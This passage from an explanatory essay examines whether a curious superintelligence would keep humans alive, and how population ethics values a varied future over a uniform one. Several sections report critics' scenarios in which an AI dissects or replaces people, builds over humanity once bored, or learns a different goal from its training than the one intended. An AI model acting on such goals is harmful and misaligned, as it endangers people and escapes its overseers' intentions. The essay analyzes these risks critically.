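Being curious about a subject doesn't make someone care about the people harmed in pursuing it. Patel mentioned that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries. Musk replied that scientists trapped in such a system will do their physics within it, and said that the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, for example, had only wanted to go to the Moon. But von Braun's passion for rockets didn't stop him from building them for the Nazis, and thousands of the concentration-camp prisoners who made them died.

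### Would it need us alive?

Even an AI that wanted to know everything about people might not need living ones. Alexander suggests that it could dissect a few thousand, learn the basic principles and then run simulations. It might use crude simulations if they took fewer resources. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan all of us, destroy the originals and eventually lose interest in the copies too. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that values people as part of its own history. They think it could satisfy that interest by preserving our brains or keeping a digital record of how our atoms were arranged.

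An AI might soon learn little from each additional person, as human genomes illustrate. A genome has about three billion letters, which take up roughly 750 megabytes at two bits each. Two people differ in about one letter in a thousand, so an AI that already had one genome would need only about five more megabytes to record the next, less than 1% as much. People's lives differ far more than their genomes do, so the AI might have much more to learn from what we do than from our biology.

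How varied our lives seem also depends on who is looking. *Elon Musk Says Common People Are Just NPCs With Limited Dialogue Trees* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Musk said in an interview that many people seem like "NPCs", the scripted background characters in video games. His example was a shopkeeper who can talk only about selling crossbows, even when the world is ending. He added that these people are definitely human. But if one human finds many others this predictable, a superintelligence might well find all of us predictable.

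Sometimes the easiest way to understand something is to simplify it. Mowshowitz points out that if an AI only wants to know where humanity is going, the easiest way to find out is to make sure it goes nowhere. Similarly, an agent rewarded for keeping a simple record of its observations would choose a dark room, where there is little to observe. An agent that wanted the learning progress Schmidhuber describes would avoid this mistake, because it would soon have nothing left to learn from a dead planet. Musk's plan therefore depends on engineers choosing the right kind of curiosity and getting the AI to adopt it.

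Alexander doubts that engineers can give an AI the kind of curiosity they intend, because they reward behaviour, and many different goals lead to the same behaviour during training. He imagines an AI that searches Guatemala for lost Mayan cities, sends probes to Neptune's moons and passes every test of curiosity. It might actually have learned to want to know where every atom in the solar system is, with more weight on the atoms that interest people. Once it was powerful enough, it might clear out the solar system, because it could know everything about empty space.

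He admires the motive behind the plan and cares a great deal about curiosity, but he would rather build an AI that follows orders. Its owner could tell it to be as curious as possible, and could tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. Musk gives up that safeguard in advance because he doesn't think it could last. If Musk is right that nobody will control a superintelligence, a good first goal matters even more, and none of these critics thinks curiosity alone is good enough.

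### A fascination that ends

Schmidhuber also expects AIs to be curious, but not to stay interested in us. In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he predicted that AIs would at first be fascinated by life and by their own origins in human civilisation. Once they understood these things completely, they would lose interest, as he thinks everyone does. They would then find other AIs the most interesting sources of information.

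His essay for Scientific American gives another reason for them to leave. Earth's thin layer of life receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so most of the energy and material that robots could use is in space. He expects some AIs to study life for as long as they don't fully understand it, but most to be more interested in the opportunities elsewhere. He predicts that they will build self-copying factories in the asteroid belt and spread through the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. Humans won't play a significant part in this, but he thinks that is fine because he regards our civilisation as one step in the universe's progress towards greater complexity.

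Musk hopes that AIs will protect us because we interest them, whereas Schmidhuber told Fridman that, at least in the long run, their lack of interest would protect us. An AI that is bored with people won't put them in tanks, as in Alexander's list of experiments. But people have little interest in most ants and still build roads over their nests. In the square-root model, an AI with no interest in people would gain only a quarter of a billionth by taking Earth's light, but it would have no reason to turn that down. Schmidhuber also expects trillions of kinds of AI to compete intensely, and a single one that wanted Earth's materials and could get them would be enough to endanger us.

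On his account, the AIs might experiment on us while we still fascinated them, then build over us once we didn't. A curious AI would be safest for us if it wanted to watch people live undisturbed and never felt it had finished. Musk seems to hope for this when he says an AI would want to see how humanity develops. But it might be able to predict most of that without us, and the rest might look like noise to it.

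People can stay interested in things they understand. One reader of *In Praise of Boredom* asked whether a musician who has spent a lifetime studying a Bach partita loses interest in it just because he can analyze it completely. Many don't, but they have little left to learn about the piece, so they keep playing because they love it. An AI would need something like that love to keep people safe after it understood them, and Musk's plan gives it only curiosity.

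### What might we have in common?

There are still some reasons to expect an AI's interests to overlap with ours. The same physical laws apply everywhere, so an AI that builds engines will study heat just as human engineers do. Different minds can also discover the same things independently. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go purely by playing against itself. It rediscovered several sequences of moves that human players had worked out over centuries, then came to prefer variations that people hadn't known. Professional players have since learned a great deal from such programs.

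Go players who want to win will tend to look for the same good moves, however, because the game has a fixed aim. Mathematics has no such aim, and mathematicians choose a few of its endless true statements to care about. Many of them aren't satisfied with knowing that a statement is true and also want to understand why.

An AI and a mathematician could agree on every theorem and still want different things from mathematics. What counts as understanding also depends on the mind. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Many mathematicians found the proof unsatisfying because nobody could take it all in. A mind that could hold every case at once might find it perfectly clear and see no need for a shorter one.

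An AI that starts by learning from human writing has a closer connection to us than an alien would. It can already judge fairly well which differences matter to people, so its curiosity is more likely to sort the world as ours does. But on Schmidhuber's theory, an AI that had read nearly everything people have written could also find us duller, because it would already have learned most of the patterns. What it still had to learn about us might be what people never write down, and it would have to watch us to learn that.

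Schmidhuber's theory also offers a measure of beauty that any mind could use. He told Fridman that the universe would be ugly if its apparently random events had no short explanation, because "beauty is simplicity". Johannes Kepler's discovery that the planets move in ellipses let him replace long lists of positions with a few numbers, and an alien astronomer could shorten the same lists just as much. People and AIs might therefore admire many of the same laws of nature. But much of what interests people has nothing to do with short descriptions. A father watches his daughter in a school play because she is his daughter, not to improve his model of school plays, and an AI that shared his taste in physics might have no interest in watching her.

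## Is a varied and complex future better than a uniform one?

Even if an AI shared people's sense of what is interesting, the future it made would be good only if variety is valuable in itself or leads to something else that is. Yudkowsky thinks a future without variety would be nearly worthless, while some of Carlsmith's friends would happily repeat the best experience forever. This is a question in *population ethics*, which compares futures containing different people or different numbers of people. Most theories of population ethics imply that Carlsmith's friends are right.

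### How ordinary principles lead to copies

The philosopher William MacAskill explains why in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that grew out of his work with Christian Tarsney. He compares two worlds with the same enormous number of people. In Variety, they all lead very good lives that differ in almost every way, and the best lives are only a little better than the worst. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety, living the same life. MacAskill finds Variety better, but two principles that nearly all the theories include imply that Homogeneity is better.

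By the *Pareto* principle, if two worlds contain the same people, and some of them are better off in one world while nobody is worse off, that world is better. By *Anonymity*, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it. A world of three people is enough for the proof:

1. In Variety, a botanist, a drummer and a midwife have welfare levels of 10, 9 and 8.
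2. Raise the drummer and the midwife to 10, and leave the three as different from one another as before. Two people gain and nobody loses, so by Pareto the new world is better than Variety.
3. Compare the new world with Homogeneity, which contains three copies of the botanist at 10. Both worlds have three people at 10, so by Anonymity they are equally good. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

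The drummer and the midwife disappear in the third step, but under Anonymity this is no loss, because only welfare levels count. Utilitarians who add up welfare prefer a total of 30 to 27, and those who average it prefer 10 to 9. Egalitarians have no objection either, since the copies are all equally well off.

Until now the choice between variety and uniformity hasn't been a practical one, because governments that forced people to live alike mostly made them worse off. But if computers can host conscious minds, a future civilisation could search for the design that produces the most welfare per unit of energy and run as many copies as physics allows. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem. Others call it tiling the universe with hedonium, an imaginary material that produces as much pleasure as possible.

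One reader of his work suggested that the problem lies in the idea of welfare. If friendship makes a life go better, and nobody can have as good a friendship with a copy of herself as with someone different, then the people in a world of botanists could not all have a welfare of 10. The best world would need communities of different people. A civilisation could still copy the best community endlessly, but the reader found a copied, improved Earth much less troubling than a copied person.

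### Four arguments for variety

A preference for variety might be no more than a habit of valuing what is useful, since variety encourages learning and hedges against mistakes about what is good. In *Valuing Diversity* (*Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, 2024), Livermore tries to rule out such explanations. He imagines a civilisation that sends out ships, each carrying frozen embryos for a colony of a million people. It can put the same million embryos on every ship, or build fewer ships and give each a different million. Livermore stipulates that the extra colonies more than make up for the risk of relying on one population, and that the colonists don't mind having copies. He still sees a reason to prefer the unique colonies, since they would contain a wider range of experiences.

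MacAskill's first argument is another thought experiment. One possible moment of love or insight is more wonderful than anything anyone has yet felt. Another is very slightly better and takes the same resources, so the better one is repeated almost endlessly across the universe and the first never happens. He considers this a tremendous loss. But people who don't share his reaction have little reason to change their minds, and a sceptic could say the reaction comes from lives in which new experiences usually taught us something.

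His second argument is that most of us, if offered an extraordinarily long life, would choose many different wonderful experiences over repeating the best one, even with no risk of boredom. If variety is good within a life, he asks, why not across lives? A forum post, *Population ethics and the value of variety*, tests the idea with cases of amnesia. Someone who eats an ice cream, forgets it and eats the same flavour again has plausibly gained twice as much as from one. But a musician who writes a song, forgets it and writes the same song again seems to have suffered a terrible loss. On this account, simple pleasures add up even when repeated, and only some goods, especially creative ones, need to vary. A commenter pointed out that the comparison with a single life can also favour sameness. Many people want to keep one religion all their lives, so by the same reasoning it would be better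 if everyone shared one.

The third argument is that some things get special value from existing at all. Michelangelo's *David* seems worth more than any replica, and the first journey to the South Pole more than the thousandth. MacAskill suggests that lives and experiences may have this kind of value too. The first polar journey was also much harder, though, which may explain some of its greater value.

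His last argument is that valuing variety helps with other problems in population ethics. That depends on the details of the theory.

### Lighting up the landscape

On the Saturation View, every experience has a type, which is what the experience is like, and a welfare level, which is how good or bad it is. The types form a landscape in which similar types lie close together. MacAskill compares this to a colour wheel under an array of tiny lamps. A good experience sends current to the lamp above its own type and to those nearby. Each increase in current brightens a spot less than the last, and the brightness always stays below a fixed limit. Bad experiences work the same way on a separate landscape.

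value of a world = total brightness from good experiences − total brightness from bad ones

His simplified version has nine types, arranged as a three-by-three grid. The middle cell is for experiences that are barely good or barely bad, and the other eight are for stronger ones. A strong experience spreads its welfare evenly over its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. If x is the welfare that reaches a cell, then

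brightness of the cell = x / (x + 1)

The table applies this rule to two invented worlds. The varied world divides its welfare equally among the eight strong types. The uniform world has 10% more welfare, all of one type, in a cell that touches five others.

| Welfare in the varied world | Value of the varied world | Value of the uniform world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
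| 100 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| 10,000 | 9.0 | 6.0 |

In a small world, the extra welfare matters more than the variety, and the result is close to adding up the welfare. In a large world, the uniform future can't light any more cells. The full theory would need trillions of trillions of cells or more, so repeating one type everywhere would achieve only a minute fraction of the possible value. An agent whose own goal had diminishing returns for each kind of thing would spread its resources in a similar way, but MacAskill is describing what is good, regardless of what agents want.

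On the Saturation View, a second blissful life is worth almost as much as the first, whether or not it is an exact copy, and near-copies lose their value only once there are vast numbers of them. MacAskill, in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, contrasts this with an idea from Scott Alexander's story "Answer to Job", in which God explains that two people in identical perfect bliss are really one person. An exact copy then adds nothing, but a copy that sees a background object in a slightly different shade counts in full. If that were right, the best future would be an enormous number of almost identical lives, as in Yudkowsky's example of the aliens and their recoloured pixels.

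The theory also avoids what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If only total welfare counts, then any population of wonderful lives is worse than some larger population of lives barely worth living. In the nine-cell version, barely good experiences light only the middle cell, so no number of them can be worth as much as 1. MacAskill defends this restriction by saying that a bike ride can be barely pleasant but a flash of creative insight can't. But he also says that he shaped the landscape partly to get acceptable verdicts, so avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is weak evidence that the theory is true.

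Livermore's version, which he calls heteric welfarism, has no such barrier. He weighs diversity of experience against the amount of welfare and how fairly people share it, and accepts that a large population with extraordinarily varied lives, each barely worth living, might be better than a small one with excellent lives. He thinks Parfit's example repels people partly because they picture many similar lives.

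Livermore and MacAskill also disagree about what should vary. In one imagined world, three people each spend one day sailing, one day painting and one day with their grandchildren. In another, the same nine days are divided differently, so that one person sails twice and another paints twice. The experiences are equally varied in both worlds, but in the first all three lives are the same. Livermore favours counting lives, because it is hard to cut a life into separate experiences. That raises the question of whether a doctor with scarce medicine should save members of a rare culture before the same number of people from a common one. He allows that equal respect for people may mean the doctor should not. MacAskill leans towards counting experiences, partly because counting lives could mean helping people with unusual lives ahead of worse-off people with ordinary ones.

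### Who benefits from variety?

Two hermits live on planets that never make contact. One spends the evening listening to a cello, the other swimming in a warm sea, and the evenings are equally good. If the second hermit had listened to a cello too, and enjoyed it just as much, the universe would have been less varied, but neither hermit would have been worse off.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to MacAskill that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. MacAskill replies that he is making a claim about the pattern of value in the world, and that strict Pareto would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or nature beyond what they add to people's welfare. This is a fair reply to anyone who already accepts such values, but it won't persuade hedonists, who think only pleasure and pain matter.

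His other reply returns to the comparison with a single life. Someone who chooses a varied life gives some of her moments less than the best possible experience, but this is no ground for complaint, because her life as a whole is richer. If the boundaries between people aren't morally deep, the same holds for the universe. But many people think they are deep. A patient may accept a painful operation for her own later benefit, but a surgeon may not put her through one to benefit a stranger. Also, one person lives through all of a varied life, whereas nobody lives through all the lives in Variety.

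Livermore compares diversity to equality, which is also a feature of the whole population that no individual experiences. The comparison gives him only limited support, because making an unequal world equal changes how well somebody's life goes, while giving the second hermit a cello does not.

Some hedonists welcome uniform bliss. MacAskill grants that his theory probably won't persuade them, but asks them to consider whether they would want variety in their own lives, and how many unwelcome results follow from adding up welfare. Besides the Repugnant Conclusion, these include *fanaticism*, in which a tiny chance of an astronomically good future outweighs the certainty of a wonderful one. The Saturation View avoids this because no future can be better than a fully lit landscape.

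The ceiling also has awkward results. A reader of Forethought's newsletter summary pointed out that once the world was saturated with one kind of bliss, it could be better to give one person the first M&M anyone had ever eaten than to give that bliss to infinitely many more people. In an infinite and sufficiently varied universe, every type might already be saturated somewhere far away, and then nothing anyone did would make the world better. MacAskill concedes in his draft that we may live in such a universe. He proposes a scale of value that includes amounts greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction, so that each added life still counts for a tiny amount.

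Another criticism accepts that variety matters, but not as an end in itself. The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* argues that people need variety to find out what is valuable. The essay draws on John Stuart Mill, who argued that nobody can know in advance which way of life will suit whom, and that a free society learns this through "experiments in living". A theorist with a map of all possible experiences is trying to skip the experiments. By this standard, an AI that used such a map to create a trillion kinds of happy life would leave out what makes variety valuable, even if it covered every possibility. But if variety matters only for what it teaches, it might stop mattering once everyone knew which lives were best. The institute would presumably answer that nobody could ever know this, because people work out what is worth wanting by living.

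### Varied suffering

MacAskill thinks suffering is the hardest problem for his theory. If bad experiences saturate as good ones do, then by the formula for a single cell the first unit of torture adds 0.5 to the badness of the world and the thousandth adds about one-millionth, even though the thousandth victim suffers just as much as the first. In a world that already contained enough torture, adding a trillion more victims together with one barely pleasant life could even be better than doing nothing.

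He could instead let suffering add up without limit, but this would bring back fanaticism, because a guarantee of torment across a billion galaxies could then be better than near-certain bliss with a minute chance of something far worse. He prefers to say that badness saturates only after astronomical numbers of near-copies, where he thinks our intuitions may be unreliable. He admits that this makes the bad cases rare without removing them. He adds that any theory with a limit on how bad the world can get has similar results under uncertainty.

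It is also unclear whether variety makes suffering worse. MacAskill imagines Satan building one hell in which everyone suffers a different torment, and another in which everyone suffers the worst of those torments. He leans weakly towards thinking the varied hell is worse. Dante's hell is varied, but part of the horror of Sisyphus's punishment is that he pushes the same boulder up the same hill for ever. Livermore thinks suffering is equally bad whether it is common or rare.

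He reaches that view by rejecting a simpler one, on which any unusual experience adds value to the world. On the simpler view, a life of strange agony could be better than a good but ordinary one. An AI that wanted new experiences for their own sake would have the values he rejects. It would have reason to try unfamiliar kinds of pain, since they would be as new to it as unfamiliar kinds of joy, and only some other concern would stop it.

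In the nine-cell model, suppose such an AI produced 100 units of good experience and 100 of bad, each spread over all eight strong types. If good and bad saturate in the same way, the world's value is 8.2 − 8.2 = 0. If suffering instead adds up linearly, the value is about −92, or about −9,991 with 10,000 units of each, so a larger and more thorough explorer would make a worse world.

### Complexity with nobody there

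Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) pictures a society with structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but with no one who is conscious or whose welfare matters. He calls it "a Disneyland with no children". Competition might produce such a society, as in Bostrom's scenario of minds that outsource their thinking, and so might a curious AI. Schmidhuber's reward for learning is a count of the bits a program has saved, and nobody knows whether a mind built around that count would feel anything.

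Both defenders of variety would give this society a value of zero. On the Saturation View, only experiences or other things with a welfare level count toward a world's value. Livermore similarly thinks that worlds matter only through subjective experience, so he disagrees with the philosopher G. E. Moore. In 1903 Moore asked readers to imagine one world as beautiful as possible and another as ugly as possible, neither of which anyone could ever see. He thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. Livermore sees no moral difference between them.

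Moore's example can mislead us, because we have to picture the beautiful world to imagine it, and the picture pleases us. Later in the same book, *Principia Ethica*, Moore himself wrote that the value of unseen beauty is negligible compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. Someone who agrees with him would count a galaxy of unconscious machinery as slightly better than a galaxy of gravel, but would give up nearly all of the machinery for one inhabited planet.

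A person who donates to a rainforest she will never see might go further and say that intricate things are valuable in themselves. But a rainforest is full of animals that probably have experiences, so her donation is a poor test of whether she values complexity for its own sake. A better test would be whether she would pay to protect an equally complex pattern of crystals inside a dead moon.

### What convergence is worth to different people

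A hedonist cares how much AIs enjoy their work, so whether they converge on curiosity matters little to her in itself. Her ideal universe might be one ecstatic mind copied everywhere, and a curious AI would power telescopes with energy that could have run more copies. She may still prefer a curious AI to a paperclip maker, since a mind that explores might also be happy. But a way to make AIs happy would be more useful to her than proof that they would all be curious.

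A pluralist, who values knowledge, friendship, beauty and achievement as well as pleasure, has more to gain from a lastingly curious AI, which would reliably produce knowledge or something like it, whatever else it neglected. If she adds these goods together, a universe of discoverers without friendship is worth a fair amount, but if she multiplies them, as Yudkowsky's examples suggest, it may be worth nothing. She also has to decide whether an unconscious machine can know anything in the sense she cares about.

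This question matters most to someone who believes variety is valuable. On the full Saturation View, a universe that repeats a single blissful experience has almost none of the value it could have had, while a hedonist would consider it close to perfect. MacAskill also concludes from the view that even a future of joyful and highly diverse lives could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all of them were human or inspired by humans, with no alien or AI forms of experience. Someone who values variety therefore has a reason to want some minds very unlike ours, provided that they are conscious and their lives are good.

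Curiosity alone would be an unreliable way to get a varied future. A curious AI may learn what a new kind of joy is like from a few cases and move on, but on the Saturation View that joy remains worth creating until there are astronomical numbers of near-copies. The AI might also study all the possible kinds of experience in theory and create almost none of them. Even happy minds free to live as they liked might leave most kinds uncreated, because if each looked for the best life for itself, they might all find the same one. MacAskill calls variety a possible moral public good for this reason. As with clean air, everyone could want variety and still fail to produce it without an agreement, in this case that different groups would live in different ways.
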